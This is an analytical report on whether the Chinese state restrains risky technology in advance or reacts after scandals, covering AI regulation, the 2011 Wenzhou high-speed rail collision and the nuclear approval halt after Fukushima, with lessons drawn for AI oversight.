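# How the Chinese State Responds to Risky-Technology Scandals, and What That Suggests for AI Oversight

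## The question, and how China makes rules for risky technology

China's party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, oversees several technologies that can do serious harm when they fail. The older ones are high-speed rail, nuclear power and human gene editing. Artificial intelligence (AI) joined them in 2021, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that controls online content, led the drafting of the country's first major binding rule on algorithms. In each field, officials want the technology quickly, for growth and national standing, but they also want to avoid accidents that anger the public.

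How they handle that tension probably matters more for AI than for trains. A train collision is visible within minutes, kills a limited number of people, and leaves wreckage for investigators. A state that tightens its rules after every such accident will end up with fairly safe trains, though only after people have died. The same habit would help much less against an AI failure that is very severe the first time, or one that nobody notices for months, because people have to see the harm and still be able to respond to it. So it matters whether the Chinese state restricts dangerous technology in advance or mainly acts after a scandal, and pessimists and optimists about Chinese AI accidents disagree on this.

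### Restraint in advance and reaction after scandal

*Advance restraint* is a binding limit that the authorities enforce on a dangerous activity before it has caused a public harm in China. *Reaction after scandal* is a limit, punishment or reorganisation prompted by a harm becoming public. Speeches, ethical principles and unenforced rules do not count as advance restraint.

Few real cases fall wholly on one side, because the reaction to one accident usually produces a rule that restrains the next operator. The State Council, the central government's cabinet, which sits above the ministries, puts mining companies, builders and makers of dangerous chemicals, fireworks and explosives under a system of safety licences in its *Regulations of the Work Safety License Regulation* (2013). The system restrains the owner of a new mine in advance, but it was a late response for the industry as a whole,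 since miners had been dying in Chinese mines for decades before the State Council first issued the regulation in January 2004.

An accident abroad also blurs the line. Chinese leaders halted new nuclear approvals after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The halt counts as advance restraint because no Chinese reactor had failed, but it was prompted by a catastrophe.

A single rule can also combine a precaution with a response to harm. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what appears in a user's feed, to a party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps. The party acted as a precaution because it feared losing its hold on what people read. Then journalists and academics documented how algorithmic schedules pushed food delivery riders into dangerous work, the public protested, and the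 drafters added protections for workers.

Sometimes the timing of rule changes depends on something other than foresight or scandal. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. If they are right, rules may tighten without an accident and loosen even when the technology has become no safer.

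### The legal instruments, in order of force

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the ranking of Chinese legal texts. The National People's Congress is the national legislature, and its Standing Committee passes laws between full sessions. The order below omits the constitution, which ranks highest, and local legislation.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Can it create a new approval? | Example |
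|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Administrative Licensing Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, over the premier's signature | Yes, where no law yet covers the matter | Work safety licensing |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | One or more ministries or agencies | No, it can only fill in the details of an existing one | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
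| Guideline, opinion or technical standard | Ministries, expert committees, standards bodies | No | Draft security requirements for generative AI |

The higher instruments take longer to make. A bill normally goes through three rounds of deliberation in the Standing Committee, which takes six to fourteen months according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. Two rounds are enough if there is broad agreement, and one is enough in an emergency. If a law leaves details to a ministry, the ministry then has up to a year to write them.

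A ministry needs only a meeting and its head's signature to adopt a departmental rule. The CAC published its draft rule on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and the final text that December. It published its draft rule on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) in April 2023 and the final text that July.

Ministries can act this quickly, but their powers are narrower. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not reduce the rights of citizens or companies, or add to their duties, without grounds in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. When a matter falls to several ministries, they must either issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation. AI falls to many of them. Seven bodies signed the generative AI measures, and the CAC and four other agencies issued newer measures on AI services that imitate human personality,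 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Since all departmental rules have equal force, a cautious ministry cannot overrule an eager one, and only the State Council can settle a conflict between their rules.

A document's title is a poor guide to its legal rank, and it is safer to look at who signed it. NPC Observer notes that a few of the legislature's own statutes are titled "regulations" or "measures", while writers in English routinely call the CAC's departmental rules "regulations".

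A document's legal rank is also a poor guide to its practical effect. The Legislation Law does not rank documents from the party's Central Committee, yet Sheehan found that a 2020 Central Committee outline was the first party policy document to call for action on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and binding rules on both followed within two years. Low-ranking documents can matter too. A standards committee associated with the CAC wrote the draft security requirements for generative AI, and Singer and Sheehan say such standards gave developers a clearer path to compliance than the measures had.

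China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced preparations for one in June 2023, but the government later postponed the plan. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes how agencies instead regulate AI largely through measures for particular technologies. Scholars have drafted model AI laws, one of which includes licences for high-risk AI, but the drafts have no legal effect.

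### Approval and filing

An *approval* is permission that an authority must grant before an activity may begin. A *filing* registers an activity with an authority, which may examine it. Some rules require the activity to wait for the result, and others don't. Wang (2023) contrasts filing with licensing in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of filing in Chinese administrative law. A licensing system bans an activity in general, and a licence lifts the ban for one applicant. A filing system bans nothing but requires people to report what they do, so that officials can check on them later.

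The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019) allows licences for activities that directly affect national security, public safety, health or life. Lawmakers can choose not to require one where the market, an industry body or later supervision can handle the problem. Laws, administrative regulations and State Council decisions can create licences, as can local legislation where no national text exists. A provincial government can create a provisional licence for one year. Ministries are not on the list, so the CAC would apparently need the State Council or the legislature to act before it could require a licence to train a powerful AI model.

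For more than a decade, official policy has tended to avoid requiring prior approval. The State Council's *国务院关于第六批取消和调整行政审批项目的决定* (2012) cancelled or changed 314 approvals, ruled out prior approval where later supervision would be enough, and forbade ministries to create approvals in disguise. The State Council's notice *国务院关于在全国推开“证照分离”改革的通知* (2018) turned some business approvals into filings but made exceptions for interests such as public safety, national security and public health. A dangerous technology can therefore still be made subject to prior approval, but someone has to justify the requirement.

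The change is larger on paper than in practice. Shen (2014), in *解困行政审批改革的新路径*, found that officials cut approvals openly and brought them back covertly, and that the reform came in bursts. Filing is one way to bring approvals back. Wang identifies a "licence-type filing", in which officials examine the substance beforehand and nobody may proceed until they accept the filing, and argues that this is simply a licence under another name. In 2020 the market regulator in Hefei used a mere notice to bar companies that had not filed from maintaining lifts there.

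China's registry of algorithms raises the same doubt. Under the rule on recommendation algorithms, a company files within ten working days after its service starts, which is plainly registration. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, describes a second, unofficially named procedure for generative AI models open to the public. Before launch, officials try out the model using test accounts from the company, which adjusts it until they are satisfied. Bit Wise cites two scholars who describe this differently. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many firms now only have to register their security assessments, whereas Sheehan holds that regulators have treated registration more like licensing, by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

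The interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots in 2024, although Bit Wise's informants contradicted one another on details and described a procedure that kept changing. Officials therefore have a way to stop a model before launch, but the informants expected the tests to centre on political content, and there is little evidence that officials look for other dangers. If this procedure amounts to an approval, it rests on departmental rules, which cannot lawfully create one.

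### Promoters who are also police

A regulator's power to stop an activity does little good if the regulator wants it to go ahead. The State Council's *国务院关于“先照后证”改革后加强事中事后监管的意见* (2015), an opinion on supervising businesses after they open, assigns supervision of each activity to whoever approves it, and of each sector to whoever is in charge of it. This makes it clear whom to blame and gives the job to bodies with relevant expertise. It also tends to put the ministry responsible for an industry's growth in charge of policing it.

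In AI, the overlap exists at several levels. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 national AI development plan, and an expert committee connected to the ministry then wrote the ethical principles. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second signatory to the generative AI measures. Liaoning Province aims to have a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027, according to Singer and Sheehan, and provincial cyberspace authorities receive the test accounts that Bit Wise describes. State-owned companies have rushed to deploy models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, partly to show that they are advancing the leadership's priorities. When such a company runs a risky system, its managers are responsible for both expansion and the first line of safety checks, and a regulator who orders a halt costs the state money.

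However, a state that owns the operator, or appoints the officials who promote it, can halt work very quickly and without a court case once the top leadership decides to. The overlap weakens routine checks more than emergency action, which is one reason to look separately at what happened before and after a harm.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions make a train crash, a reactor programme and an AI rule comparable.

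1. *Did a binding rule exist beforehand?* Scope matters here as much as rank. The generative AI measures cover services offered to the public, and as The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains, research and internal use are exempt. A laboratory could run a hazardous model in-house without breaching them.
2. *Could someone with authority have stopped the activity?* An approval gives an official that power, and a true filing mostly does not. An inspector may hold it too, or an ethics committee, the body inside a hospital, university or company that must review research before it starts. Where such a person existed and let the activity go on, a stricter rule alone would probably not have helped.
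3. *What set off the response?* It may have been deaths at home, an accident abroad or a report in the press. It may have been no harm at all. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the CAC's rules "problem-driven", but the problem behind the generative AI draft was the sudden success of an American product, ChatGPT.
4. *How long did a binding change take?* The clock starts when the trigger becomes public and stops when a new rule takes effect. A moratorium, a temporary official halt to an activity or to new approvals for it, can come within days and needs separate counting.
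5. *Did the restraint last?* Chinese authorities often use campaign-style enforcement, short and intense action on orders from above, in contrast to steady inspection. A moratorium is meant to end, so the test is whether stricter standards outlived it.

### Why these cases, and what they leave out

Rail, nuclear power and gene editing are useful cases because the state was promoting all three when something went wrong, and because enough documents survive to answer most of the questions. They also cover three different sources of trouble, and an AI failure could resemble any of them. In 2011, trains collided on the state's own railway at Wenzhou, and the Fukushima nuclear accident happened in another country. In 2018, a scientist announced that he had already edited the genes of babies.

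These are still a handful of famous cases, and choosing cases by their fame biases the sample, because a study that starts from scandals will find reactions to scandal. Including the ordinary regulation of nuclear plants and the AI rules that came before any great harm corrects for this a little.

The available evidence understates both how often officials stop dangerous projects in advance and how often oversight fails. When an inspector quietly refuses a dangerous project, no disaster follows and few people hear of it. When officials or a company conceal an accident, there is no scandal and perhaps no response. Nobody outside the system can say which is understated more. The AI registry has the same problem on a small scale. By Singer and Sheehan's figures, the authorities accepted 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before, but they publish only the successes. The public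 record would therefore look the same whether a regulator had kept a dangerous model off the market for a year or had never encountered one. One of Bit Wise's lawyers doubted that a company can really fail, since it may always adjust the model and try again.

The Wenzhou and Fukushima cases also date from 2011, before Xi Jinping took over the party leadership in late 2012. He has since drawn far more power to the centre, so the officials who would face an AI accident now are under different pressures from those of 2011.

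## The Wenzhou train collision of 2011

On the evening of 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, a city on China's east coast. Forty people died and 172 were injured. The Ministry of Railways had planned the line, written the safety rules and accepted the signalling equipment, and the dispatcher worked for one of its regional bureaus. Beijing Review's *Design Flaws, Mismanagement Blamed for Train Crash* (2011) points out that the ministry had been both regulator and operator since its founding. This makes Wenzhou an extreme case of a promoter regulating itself.

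### How the trains collided

A railway keeps trains apart by dividing the track into sections and normally letting only one train into each at a time. To detect trains, engineers run a weak electric current through the rails of each section. A train's wheels short-circuit this *track circuit*, and the loss of current shows that the section is occupied. A computer at the station collects the readings, sets the signals and sends codes through the rails to following trains. Onboard equipment reads the codes and brakes the train if the track ahead is occupied, even if the driver does nothing.

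Fast trains need this equipment because their drivers cannot see far enough ahead to stop in time. In *Timed Fault Tree Models of the China Yongwen Railway Accident*, Lu, Peng and colleagues put the required gap between trains running at 350 kilometres an hour (km/h) at six to eight kilometres. They calculate that a train whose brakes failed could cross that gap in about 65 seconds.

A thunderstorm hit Wenzhou that evening. Li, Tang and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, date the severe lightning to between 19:27 and 19:34. A fuse failed in the LKD2-T1, the signalling equipment at Wenzhou South station, and according to Railway Gazette this apparently knocked out train detection on part of the line. A technician noticed three faulty signals but missed a fourth, which was showing a false green. Maintenance workers also overlooked a failure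 alarm and left the faulty equipment in use, against the repair procedure.

Two trains were running late towards Wenzhou South. D3115 reached Yongjia, the station before it, at 19:51, and D301 arrived there at 20:12. The dispatcher, Zhang Hua, knew that some signals ahead were defective. A red signal there could mean either a train on the track or a broken track circuit. He sent D3115 on, telling its driver to drive by sight past any red signals and stay below 20 km/h.

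Onboard equipment stopped D3115 on the faulty stretch. The driver tried to override it and took more than seven minutes to get the train moving again. During that time he called the dispatcher six times and the station operator called him three times, but none of the calls connected.

Meanwhile the control centre's display showed the section where D3115 was standing as clear. Zhang sent D301 on from Yongjia as normal, and nobody warned its driver, Pan Yiheng, about the train in front of him or the faulty signals. D301 also received no code to brake. When D3115 finally moved, it rolled into the next section, where the track circuit worked, and reappeared on the display. The dispatchers tried to reach Pan by radio. Less than a minute later, at 20:30:05, D301 hit D3115 at 99 km/h. Six carriages derailed, and several fell from the viaduct.

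The collision could easily have killed more people. In a reconstruction three days later, the Zhengzhou Evening News (2011) estimated that D301 was travelling at about 180 km/h when Pan saw the tail lights ahead and braked, and that most of the carriages would have gone over the edge if he hadn't.

Zhang's mistake is easier to understand given what he was doing at the time. Li and colleagues describe a twelve-hour shift spent watching a screen. In the seven minutes between sending off the two trains, he checked on other stations and handled eight other trains. He also used a train coming the other way to check the track. He believed that the signalling could not fail dangerously. The station had also switched to an emergency mode in which its own operator was supposed to control nearby trains, but the rules still required everyone to obey the dispatcher. So two people had authority over D3115,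 and each could assume that the other was looking after it.

### Why the fault looked like an empty track

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if a fault leaves it in its safest condition, which on a railway usually means that the trains stop. An ordinary track circuit is fail-safe because a cut wire or a dead battery interrupts the current just as a train would. The signal turns red, and trains wait unnecessarily but safely. D3115 stopped in a similar way when its on-board equipment encountered the defective signalling and braked.

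Once the fuse had failed, the LKD2-T1 no longer had reliable information about the section and should have treated it as occupied, but it continued to treat it as clear. If it had treated the section as occupied, D301 would have received a code to stop, and the failed radio calls would not have mattered. The fault removed the automatic protection and also hid the danger from the dispatcher, who was the next line of defence. For a short time this was arguably worse than having no automatic system, because a dispatcher who knows he cannot tell which sections are occupied will normally hold trains back.

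Lightning explains little about the crash, because storms are common on that coast and a signalling system has to survive them or fail safely. On 24 July railway officials were still describing the crash as an equipment failure caused by lightning. By 28 July An Lusheng, the new head of the Shanghai Railway Bureau, was blaming badly designed signalling and undertrained staff (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). Chinese state media soon gave foreign readers the same explanation, for example in *A Deadly Crash* (Yin, 2011).

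Equipment of this type already had to meet safety integrity level 4, the most demanding level in the international standards for safety-critical systems, so the trouble was not a missing standard. The weakness also seems to have extended beyond one product. Cai and Wu (2013), in *A Realtime Train Safety and Collision Prevention System*, drew on the Wenzhou investigation and identified several common design faults in existing signalling systems.

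### How untested equipment came into service

The LKD2-T1 came from a Beijing research and design institute of China Railway Signal and Communication Corporation (CRSC), the line's main signalling contractor. Han (2012), summarising the official investigation for a railway journal, reports that the institute never set up a formal development team for the model and did not test or assess it comprehensively. The ministry then allowed the equipment into Wenzhou South before testing was finished.

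Researchers have since analysed the crash using STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modelling and Processes), a method developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT. It treats safety as a matter of control. Each level of an organisation is supposed to keep the level below it within safe limits, and analysts look for the places where it didn't. They start with something like a broken fuse or a careless dispatcher and work up through the organisation.

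Li and colleagues combined STAMP with a scheme for classifying human error, and drew on the official report, ministry documents and interviews with railway experts. At the lowest level of their analysis, the project team based the LKD2-T1 on an unfinished product, had no complete design plan, lost design documents and never fully analysed what could go wrong. The team reported its progress only orally, and its institute relied on those reports when it decided to upgrade the system. CRSC did not inspect the institute's safety management. The ministry's technical reviews had no sound basis, and the Shanghai Railway Bureau did not stop a new line from opening with equipment that nobody had properly validated.

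At least four bodies could therefore have stopped the LKD2-T1, but none did. Another approval would probably have made little difference, because the officials giving it would also have had to decide without the missing tests. The ministry was rushing to meet or beat its construction schedule, and the people reviewing the equipment worked for the organisation that wanted the line open. Li and colleagues also found that the ministry had no department specialising in safety and relied on punishment to make the Shanghai bureau follow the rules. Punishment gives staff a reason to avoid blame but does little to reveal a design flaw that none of them has noticed.

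Dong reached similar conclusions in her 2012 MIT master's thesis, *Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China*. She found no clear policy for choosing between performance and safety, and no systematic hazard analysis at any level. She recommended a professional train safety authority at the top of the system, in charge of the rules for both engineering and operations.

I̶t̶ is tempting to read a great deal into the length of these lists of failings.

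The number of causes found in the crash depends on the method. Li and colleagues count 112 causal factors but say that an earlier method found far fewer, and *An AcciMap Analysis on the China-Yongwen Railway Accident* claims to have found causes that the STAMP studies missed. The studies agree that the organisation failed as well as the equipment. This agreement is more informative than the count, although the studies rely on the same official report and so share much of their evidence.

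### The expansion and the warnings

The hurry came from Liu Zhijun, the railway minister until February 2011, and from the government that paid for his plans. *End of the high-speed myth* (Lu, Shen and Zhu), which the newspaper Southern Weekend published five days after the crash, credits him with 18,000 kilometres of new railway in eight years, including 8,358 kilometres of high-speed line. Investment from 2006 to 2010 totalled 1.98 trillion yuan, 6.3 times the total for the previous five years. In response to the 2008 global economic crisis, the government gave the ministry 1.5 trillion yuan of its 4 trillion yuan stimulus package.

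Liu's team told reporters more than once that Chinese high-speed trains would not collide. Liu reportedly rode in the cab during a test run in December 2010 and ordered the driver to hold maximum speed while a foreign engineer begged them to slow down.

A much deadlier accident three years earlier had not slowed the railway expansion. In April 2008 a speeding passenger train derailed near Zibo, in Shandong Province, and collided with another, killing 72 people. It happened on an old conventional line, under the same minister, and annual investment still rose above 700 billion yuan afterwards. The state probably responded differently to Wenzhou partly because that collision discredited a prestige project whose promoters had promised that such an accident could not happen.

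The authorities applied some restraint before the Wenzhou crash. They removed Liu in February 2011 during a corruption investigation, and his deputy chief engineer Zhang Shuguang soon afterwards. In April the new minister, Sheng Guangzu, announced that the top speed would fall from 350 to 300 km/h. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this was largely because of concern that corruption in construction had made the lines unsafe. Southern Weekend reported that the authorities had also cut that year's building plans before the crash.

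The lower speed limit counts as advance restraint, since no high-speed train had yet crashed. But it didn't address the signalling fault that showed occupied track as clear, and D301 was already travelling far below the new limit when it approached D3115. The limit also came about only because of a corruption case, and Liu might well have kept his job until July if he had been equally reckless but honest.

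A more relevant warning may have come after several trains stopped unexpectedly on the new Beijing–Shanghai line. After the Wenzhou collision, the Zhengzhou Evening News quoted an unnamed insider who said that an expert had told the press after the stoppages that data in the control system was in disarray. This account is hard to weigh, because people were already looking for warnings when the insider spoke.

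### Buried carriages and the fight over information

The State Council set up an investigation team the day after the crash. That day Sheng also apologised and ordered a two-month safety check, and the ministry sacked three officials of the Shanghai bureau, according to the timeline in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011). But workers at the site had dug a pit and pushed the front of a train and other wreckage into it. The ministry announced that the line was fit for traffic again at 19:00 on 24 July, less than a day after the collision. Rescuers had pulled a little girl alive from the wreck about an hour and a half earlier.

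Many people concluded that the ministry was destroying evidence. When reporters questioned the official explanation, the ministry's spokesman, Wang Yongping, replied that he believed it whether they did or not. The ministry dismissed him on 16 August.

An unnamed railway employee told the Zhengzhou Evening News that the crews simply needed space for heavy machinery, and that railway workers had also buried wreckage after the 2008 crash, but only after investigators had finished with it. The official report later gave a similar account, saying that the Shanghai bureau had followed past practice and stopped before burying any vital evidence. Investigators had the wreckage moved to another station within three days of the crash.

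This explanation is plausible. The State Council's regulation on railway accidents, first issued in 2007, requires railway companies to restore normal traffic as soon as possible and forbids anyone to obstruct a line's reopening, so the haste was habitual and had legal backing. But the regulation also puts the railway authority in charge of both the rescue and the investigation. Even if nobody at Wenzhou meant to hide anything, the organisation under suspicion controlled the evidence during the first hours, and the public had no good way to check its account.

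The party's propaganda authorities told the press to limit its coverage, but part of the press did not comply. Some of the sharpest questions came from state outlets. Xinhua, the official news agency, asked how the trains could have collided despite lightning protection, automatic collision prevention and human staff. A website belonging to the party's main newspaper ran the headline "No Development Without Safety", which ISHN's *China's unease over safety standards* (2011) reported abroad. Southern Weekend published its long account of Liu's ambitions while the crash was still in the news.

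The pressure soon led to two concessions. Under the railway regulation, officials had discussed compensation of 500,000 yuan per death with some families. By 29 July they had switched to ordinary liability law and raised the figure to 915,000 yuan. The State Council also changed the investigation team's membership after critics objected to its ties to the ministry. Neither concession would have been likely if censors had suppressed the story in the first week.

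In a Chinese study of how information spread after the crash, Zhang (2019) argues that fragmentary news and an unclear situation fed rumours and damaged the government's credibility. He recommends full publicity and an open, anonymous system for reporting accidents. The reporting system seems more useful for prevention, since staff could report a fault before it killed anyone.

### The report of 28 December

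Regulations required the investigators to report by 20 November. They missed the deadline with little explanation, and state media complained, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash*. The report appeared on the State Administration of Work Safety's website on 28 December. It blamed serious design flaws in the control equipment, poor safety management and a bad emergency response, and held 54 people responsible.

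The investigation report was rather open by the standards of Chinese accident reports. It named individuals and included recorded conversations between the drivers and the dispatcher. The State Council also criticised the ministry's handling of the rescue and its slow release of information (The Financial Express, *China blames design flaws for rail crash*, 2011).

The report was more cautious about blaming senior officials. It assigned the main responsibility to Liu, Zhang Shuguang and Ma Cheng, the former head of CRSC. Liu and Zhang had lost their posts before the crash, and Ma had died of a heart attack in August. Sheng, the serving minister, had to make a self-criticism to the State Council. Several officials lost their party posts and others received reprimands. Prosecutors were investigating separately, but that day the government announced no criminal charges over the crash. Radio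 Free Asia's *Anger Over Crash Report* describes Chinese internet users complaining that the government was still evading responsibility.

They had a point, although Liu probably did deserve some of the blame. He had driven the expansion, and his ministry had accepted the equipment. But the State Council had given him the stimulus money, and its own investigators were unlikely to ask whether it should have. Railway Gazette notes that the report addresses whether rapid construction contributed to the faults, but not whether similar problems existed elsewhere. They apparently did, or officials at least feared so, because the ministry modified the controls on two other railways as well as the one at Wenzhou.

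### What changed, and for how long

The first binding change came on 10 August, 18 days after the crash, when the State Council decided to lower the operating speeds of high-speed trains. The ministry halted railway construction and recalled the flawed signalling equipment. Xin lists three lines with modified controls: Ningbo–Wenzhou, Guangzhou–Zhuhai and Hainan's eastern line. A separate recall took 54 trains off the Beijing–Shanghai line for repairs after equipment failures caused delays.

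Investment fell from over 700 billion yuan in 2010 to 469 billion in 2011, and the ministry planned only 400 billion for 2012. The cuts reflected a shortage of money as well as caution about safety. The ministry owed 2.1 trillion yuan by the middle of 2011, and the government was tightening credit. The crash also frightened investors, which made it harder for the ministry to borrow or sell bonds. Some of the restraint on building therefore came from lenders and was likely to last only while money was short.

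The leadership never gave up the high-speed rail programme. At the meeting where it received the investigation report, the State Council reaffirmed high-speed rail as the right direction. Two days after the investigation closed, Xinhua reported the approval of a new $1.4 billion high-speed line between Xi'an and its airport, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Blames Control System Flaws for Chinese High-Speed Rail Crash* (2012). In May 2012, Yang and Cao predicted in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan* that the accident was unlikely to affect the overall plan. As they predicted, the network kept growing, and by the end of 2015 China had 19,000 kilometres of high-speed railway, more than twice as much as at the time of the crash.

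Changes to how engineers prove that equipment is safe were more likely to last. Sun (2012), in *“7·23”旅客列车事故的重要启示*, called for stricter management of the development and approval of new railway products, the two stages at which the LKD2-T1 should have been stopped. *Review of Practices of Safety Assurance in Chinese Railway* (2015) describes how the industry adopted the European CENELEC standards for railway safety, which require a supplier to document the evidence that its equipment is safe and an independent assessor to examine it. A team that reported orally and lost its design documents could not honestly pass such an assessment. However, adopting a standard is easier than enforcing it, and the old equipment had also been subject to a demanding standard.

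The institutions changed more slowly. The State Council revised its regulation on railway accidents in November 2012, more than a year after Wenzhou, but still left the railway authority in charge of organising investigations. The government later dissolved the Ministry of Railways, and a state-owned company, China Railway, now runs the trains. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, which was that the ministry both wrote the rules and ran the trains. But the state still owns the operator and still wants the network to grow.

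### The safety record since 2011

China's high-speed rail record is hard to reconcile with the pessimists' argument that reform after such scandals has done little for public safety. No similar collision has come to light since Wenzhou, where faulty signalling hid one high-speed train from another. The network has grown enormously since then, and Li and colleagues put the number of high-speed trips at over 1.1 billion by the end of 2015. If the flaw in the LKD2-T1 signalling equipment had remained in service across such a large network, another storm would quite possibly have exposed it.

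Fatal accidents have happened since the Wenzhou collision. In June 2022 a high-speed train hit a landslide in Guizhou Province and derailed, killing the driver. On 27 November 2025 a test train carrying earthquake-detection equipment struck construction workers at a station in Kunming, in the south-west, killing 11 and injuring two. According to initial reports, the workers had gone onto the track without waiting for the dispatcher's order.

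The Kunming accident killed workers rather than passengers, so we can infer little from it about passenger safety on China's high-speed trains. But it resembles the human failures in the Wenzhou collision, in which maintenance workers, the station operator and the dispatcher each failed to tell the others what they were doing. The reforms may have improved the equipment more than the habits of the people working around it, but one accident with only a provisional explanation is weak evidence for that.

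The good record also doesn't prove that the reforms caused it. Serious collisions between high-speed trains are so rare that several years without one could be luck, and near misses seldom become public. High-speed lines elsewhere have gone for decades without a fatal collision, so the Chinese network may have outgrown its early problems. Still, the recall removed a known defect, which very likely helped. The claim that reform achieved little is much more convincing about the pace of construction, which recovered within a few years, than about passenger safety.

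The failure at Wenzhou was also unusually easy to correct. Investigators could trace it to one model of signalling equipment, railway staff knew where that model was installed, and engineers already understood what fail-safe equipment should do. The ministry could therefore repair the defect without slowing the rail programme for long, and the leadership never had to choose between safety and expansion.

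## The halt to nuclear approvals after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. China then had the largest reactor-building programme in the world. Five days after the disaster, and four months before the Wenzhou collision, the State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants, and it did not resume them until October 2012. This case comes closest of the older ones to advance restraint, because no Chinese reactor had failed.

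### Warnings before the accident

At the start of 2011, China had 13 operating reactors with just under 11 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, and was building about twice as many. A large reactor produces roughly 1 GW. The government had planned for 40 GW by 2020, but projections had since risen to 70 or 80 GW, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*, an industry profile.

Some officials had said publicly that China's nuclear expansion was too fast. Li Ganjie, who headed the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), the civilian nuclear safety regulator, told an international conference in 2009 that over-rapid expansion could "threaten construction quality and operation safety", Reuters reported. That September, Zhang Guobao, who ran the National Energy Administration, complained of "improper" and "too fast" development in some regions. His warning is more surprising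 than Li's because his agency planned the country's energy supply. Planet Ark's *China Official Warns On Too Fast Nuclear Plans* (2009) attributes the higher targets partly to the economic stimulus package, which was also paying for the railways.

The warnings led to promises of more staff but apparently no slowdown. In October 2009 the premier announced that China would increase its nuclear safety inspectors from about 200 to more than 1,000. A year later the regulator had only about 300 employees by one count. Busby's *Time for a Safety Check* attributes the shortage to low salaries. Meanwhile the industry expected to build 57 units of a single design, the CPR-1000, which Chinese engineers had developed from French reactors of the 1970s and 1980s.

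In January 2011 the State Council's own research office advised more caution. It recommended limiting nuclear capacity in 2020 to 70 GW, building few more reactors of the CPR-1000's generation, and making the regulator larger and more independent. It preferred *Generation III* reactors, newer designs that are meant to be much less likely to melt down. Some can cool themselves for a time by gravity and natural circulation. One Chinese official, whom Busby quotes, compared them to a flush toilet because they need no power.

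The State Council had not adopted this advice by March. The economic planners at the National Development and Reform Commission were about to update the nuclear targets, very likely raising them, when the tsunami struck.

### What stopped and what did not

On 16 March 2011, the State Council ordered an immediate inspection of all nuclear facilities and tighter safety management at operating plants. It told regulators to review every plant under construction against the most advanced standards, and to stop work at once on any that fell short. It also suspended approvals of new plants until it had approved a national nuclear safety plan. China listed these four decisions in its report to the other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty (People's Republic of China, 2012).

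The effect on a reactor depended mainly on how far its builders had got.

| Reactors in March 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 in operation | They kept running and later received extra emergency equipment |
| About 26 under construction | Building continued, with minor design changes |
| Four with approval, due to start in 2011 | The State Council suspended them, and work on two began in late 2012 |
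| Coastal projects without approval | They waited for the restart and then had to meet Generation III standards |
| Inland projects | They stayed blocked after the restart |

Construction barely paused. In late April 2011, during the inspection, workers lifted the dome onto a reactor building at Yangjiang in Guangdong Province. Three new reactors began commercial operation during the halt or soon after. Inspectors had orders to stop substandard projects, but the nuclear policy researcher Yun Zhou told an industry conference in 2011 that the safety assessments had not harmed any project under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *China's pause for thought*.

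Even approved projects were halted if their builders had not yet poured concrete. Besides the four suspended units, an experimental gas-cooled reactor at Shidaowan had to wait, although it was ready for its first concrete. Drawing the line at first concrete was sensible if the aim was to limit the cost. Two reactors at Ling Ao, finished around that time, had cost 28.5 billion yuan. At that price, the 26 reactors under construction would cost about 370 billion yuan, and stopping them would have left state-owned companies paying interest on idle sites.

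The halt did hurt companies further down the supply chain. Cui, in *Public fears check Chinese nuclear*, reports that equipment suppliers were in serious trouble after more than a year without new business. Chinese firms were trying to cancel orders for shelved plants by claiming that the policy change was beyond anyone's control. Foreign suppliers contested this, and some disputes went to international mediation.

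### What the inspectors looked for

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the fuel melts unless that heat is removed. At Fukushima, the earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity for cooling at several reactors at once, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded. The Chinese inspection therefore concentrated on floods, earthquakes, the loss of all power and the management of a meltdown, which were among the eleven areas it covered.

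The safety inspection ran from March to December 2011. The NNSA, the National Energy Administration and the earthquake administration examined 41 reactors in operation or under construction, three awaiting construction, and all civilian research reactors and fuel facilities. The operators first inspected their own facilities. The regulator's technical staff then questioned them about the results, and teams visited the sites. The inspectors compared each plant with the rules in force when it was licensed, the current rules, and the latest international standards.

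The inspectors concluded that the power plants met the rules under which they had been licensed and "basically" met the current ones, though there were some real gaps. At Qinshan, on Hangzhou Bay, for example, land reclamation had raised the worst flood that engineers had to plan for, and the plant's dike could no longer hold it back. The dike had presumably been high enough when the plant opened, so the plant had become less safe even though it had not itself been changed. The NNSA ordered better flood protection, and work was under way by April 2012.

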